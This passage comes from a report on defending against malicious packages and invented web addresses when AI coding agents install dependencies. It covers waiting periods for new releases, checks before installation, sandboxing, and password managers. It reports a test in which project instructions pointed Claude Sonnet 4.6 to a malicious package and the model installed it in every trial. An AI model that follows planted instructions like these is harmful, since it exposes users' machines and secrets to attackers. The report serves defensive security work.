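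An analysis by William Woodruff, summarised in *package managers need to cool down* (2026), supports waiting seven days before installing a new release. In eight of the ten attacks he examined, the malicious release was a threat for less than a week. But these attacks relied on reaching many existing users quickly, for example through a maintainer's stolen account. A planted package under an invented name may attract only a few victims a month and go unnoticed for much longer, so a week's wait would probably help less. Waiting does help when the attacker publishes a harmless version first and a malicious one later, because the wait applies to each new release. Dependabot's delay applies only to updates, so it doesn't protect a developer who is installing the wrong package for the first time.

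*Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider* objects that waiting works only because other people install the malware first. *on dependency cooldowns* (2025) adds that nobody knows whether the eight-in-ten figure would hold if everyone waited. These objections have some force, but automated scanners can find malicious code without anyone having to install it first, as the PyPI trials showed. A more serious problem is that malware may stay inactive until the waiting period ends, as the monitoring company Datadog warns in a passage quoted in ActiveState's *beyond dependency cooldowns*.

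Delaying every release would also delay security fixes, so Dependabot exempts them. A waiting period can also conflict with other tools, such as the program by Sharma and colleagues, which makes agents use the newest release because they often choose outdated versions that may have known flaws. Without the program, Claude Opus 5.5 chose an outdated version in 29% of test runs. A team that wants both protections would need a tool that picks the newest release that has passed the waiting period.

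### Stopping an agent before it installs

A check can prevent harm only if it happens before the agent installs the package. Bagmar and Saraf had Claude Sonnet 4.6 set up a project whose instructions pointed to a malicious package, and the model installed it in all ten trials. When the researchers then asked for a security review, the model identified the problem every time, but by then the malicious code could already have run.

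Asking a person for permission is a weak safeguard if the person approves almost everything. Asking would probably work better if the agent did it only for packages new to the project, and showed each one's age, publisher and description. With 34 packages a month, that would be at most one or two questions a day.

Automatic checks don't depend on a person staying alert, but an agent may distrust them. In 11 runs, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash suspected that messages from Sharma and colleagues' program were prompt injections, because they mentioned releases newer than its training data. Claude Opus 5.5 didn't express this suspicion. The researchers attribute this to Claude Code, which instructs the model to treat messages from such checks as coming from the user.

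### Limiting the damage

An isolated environment, such as a container or a separate virtual machine, keeps a malicious package away from the rest of the computer. Isolation helps most when the environment contains nothing worth stealing. An agent that only installs packages and runs tests usually doesn't need the keys to a company's live systems.

Some programs need both secrets and an internet connection. *on dependency cooldowns* recommends separating the two permissions, so that code that can read a secret can't send it anywhere. One way is to install packages with network access but no secrets, then run the program with its secrets and access only to the servers it needs, which would not include the attacker's.

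Some installers now restrict what they download. By default, npm 12 blocks dependencies that come from a web address instead of the registry. PhantomRaven relied on such dependencies to fetch its malicious code.

Some tools save a copy of an agent's files before it runs a risky command, so the user can undo the changes. Restoring the copy doesn't make a stolen key safe, so the owner still has to cancel it. Isolation during development also doesn't protect customers if the team later ships the malicious package in its product.

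### Fake login pages

A customer who opens a bank's site from a bookmark doesn't need a model to supply the address. For a first visit, the customer can use the address printed on a bank card or statement.

A password manager stores each password with the domain it belongs to, so if a model sends a customer to an invented domain, the manager doesn't offer the password, however convincing the page looks. The customer can still copy the password by hand, but should treat it as a reason to stop if the manager unexpectedly doesn't fill it in. This check protects only existing accounts, because a fake shop can ask for card numbers or identity documents without a login.

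Neither habit helps when a developer copies an invented address into a program that sends data to it automatically. A list of allowed addresses can block the connection if whoever maintains the list takes each address from the service's documentation rather than the model's answer.
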